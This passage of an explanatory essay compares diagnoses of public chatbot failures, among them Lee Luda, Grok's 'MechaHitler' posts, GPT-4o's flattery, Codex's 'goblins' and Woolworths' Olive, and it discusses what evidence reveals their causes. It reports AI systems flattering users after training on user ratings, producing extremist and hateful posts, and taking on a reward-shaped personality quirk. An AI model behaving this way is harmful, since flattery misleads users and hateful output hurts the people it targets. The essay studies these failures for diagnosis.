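| Lee Luda | Its users taught it abuse | Stored private messages supplied its replies | The regulator's findings about the database |
| Grok on X | It had trained on extremist posts | Added instructions made it follow posts in its context | xAI's tests of individual instructions |
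| GPT-4o | Somebody had told it to flatter | Several training changes, probably including users' ratings | OpenAI's training records |
| Goblins | It had picked up an internet joke | A reward for a playful personality | Mentions by personality and an audit of rewards |
| Olive | A language model had invented a mother | A staff member had written the lines | Woolworths' statement |

All of the first guesses fit the outputs. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped much in choosing between them, because a thousand antisemitic posts could come from either bad instructions or bad training data. At one company, "MechaHitler" outputs had two different causes within days.

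The way a company fixes a problem is no better a guide to its cause. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing its instructions before it withdrew the update, and it used an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex. In both cases, it believed that the behaviour had come from training. Someone who knew only that a new instruction had worked might have concluded that the old one caused the behaviour.

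Comparisons across products or settings are more informative than single outputs. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected on 8 July, which suggests a cause specific to the bot on X. An outsider could have tested this by giving the same threads to the same model elsewhere. Timing is also useful but less reliable, since it pointed to the update responsible for GPT-4o's behaviour, but the update it pointed to for Olive was probably not the cause.

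A good diagnosis of one failure may not explain the same chatbot's next one. In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) reported a new investigation into hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. The report gave no cause. It could have been outdated instructions again, or the users' requests alone.

None of these companies or regulators attributed the behaviour to a model that updated its weights from users' messages while it was running. Six cases can't show how common such updating is, especially as they were chosen because somebody had published an explanation. Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations, since faulty code is easier to remove than a problem in a model's training, and xAI explained itself only after a scandal. Meta's footnote on BlenderBot 3's training schedule is stronger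 evidence because it appeared in a technical paper about the launch rather than in a response to the complaints.
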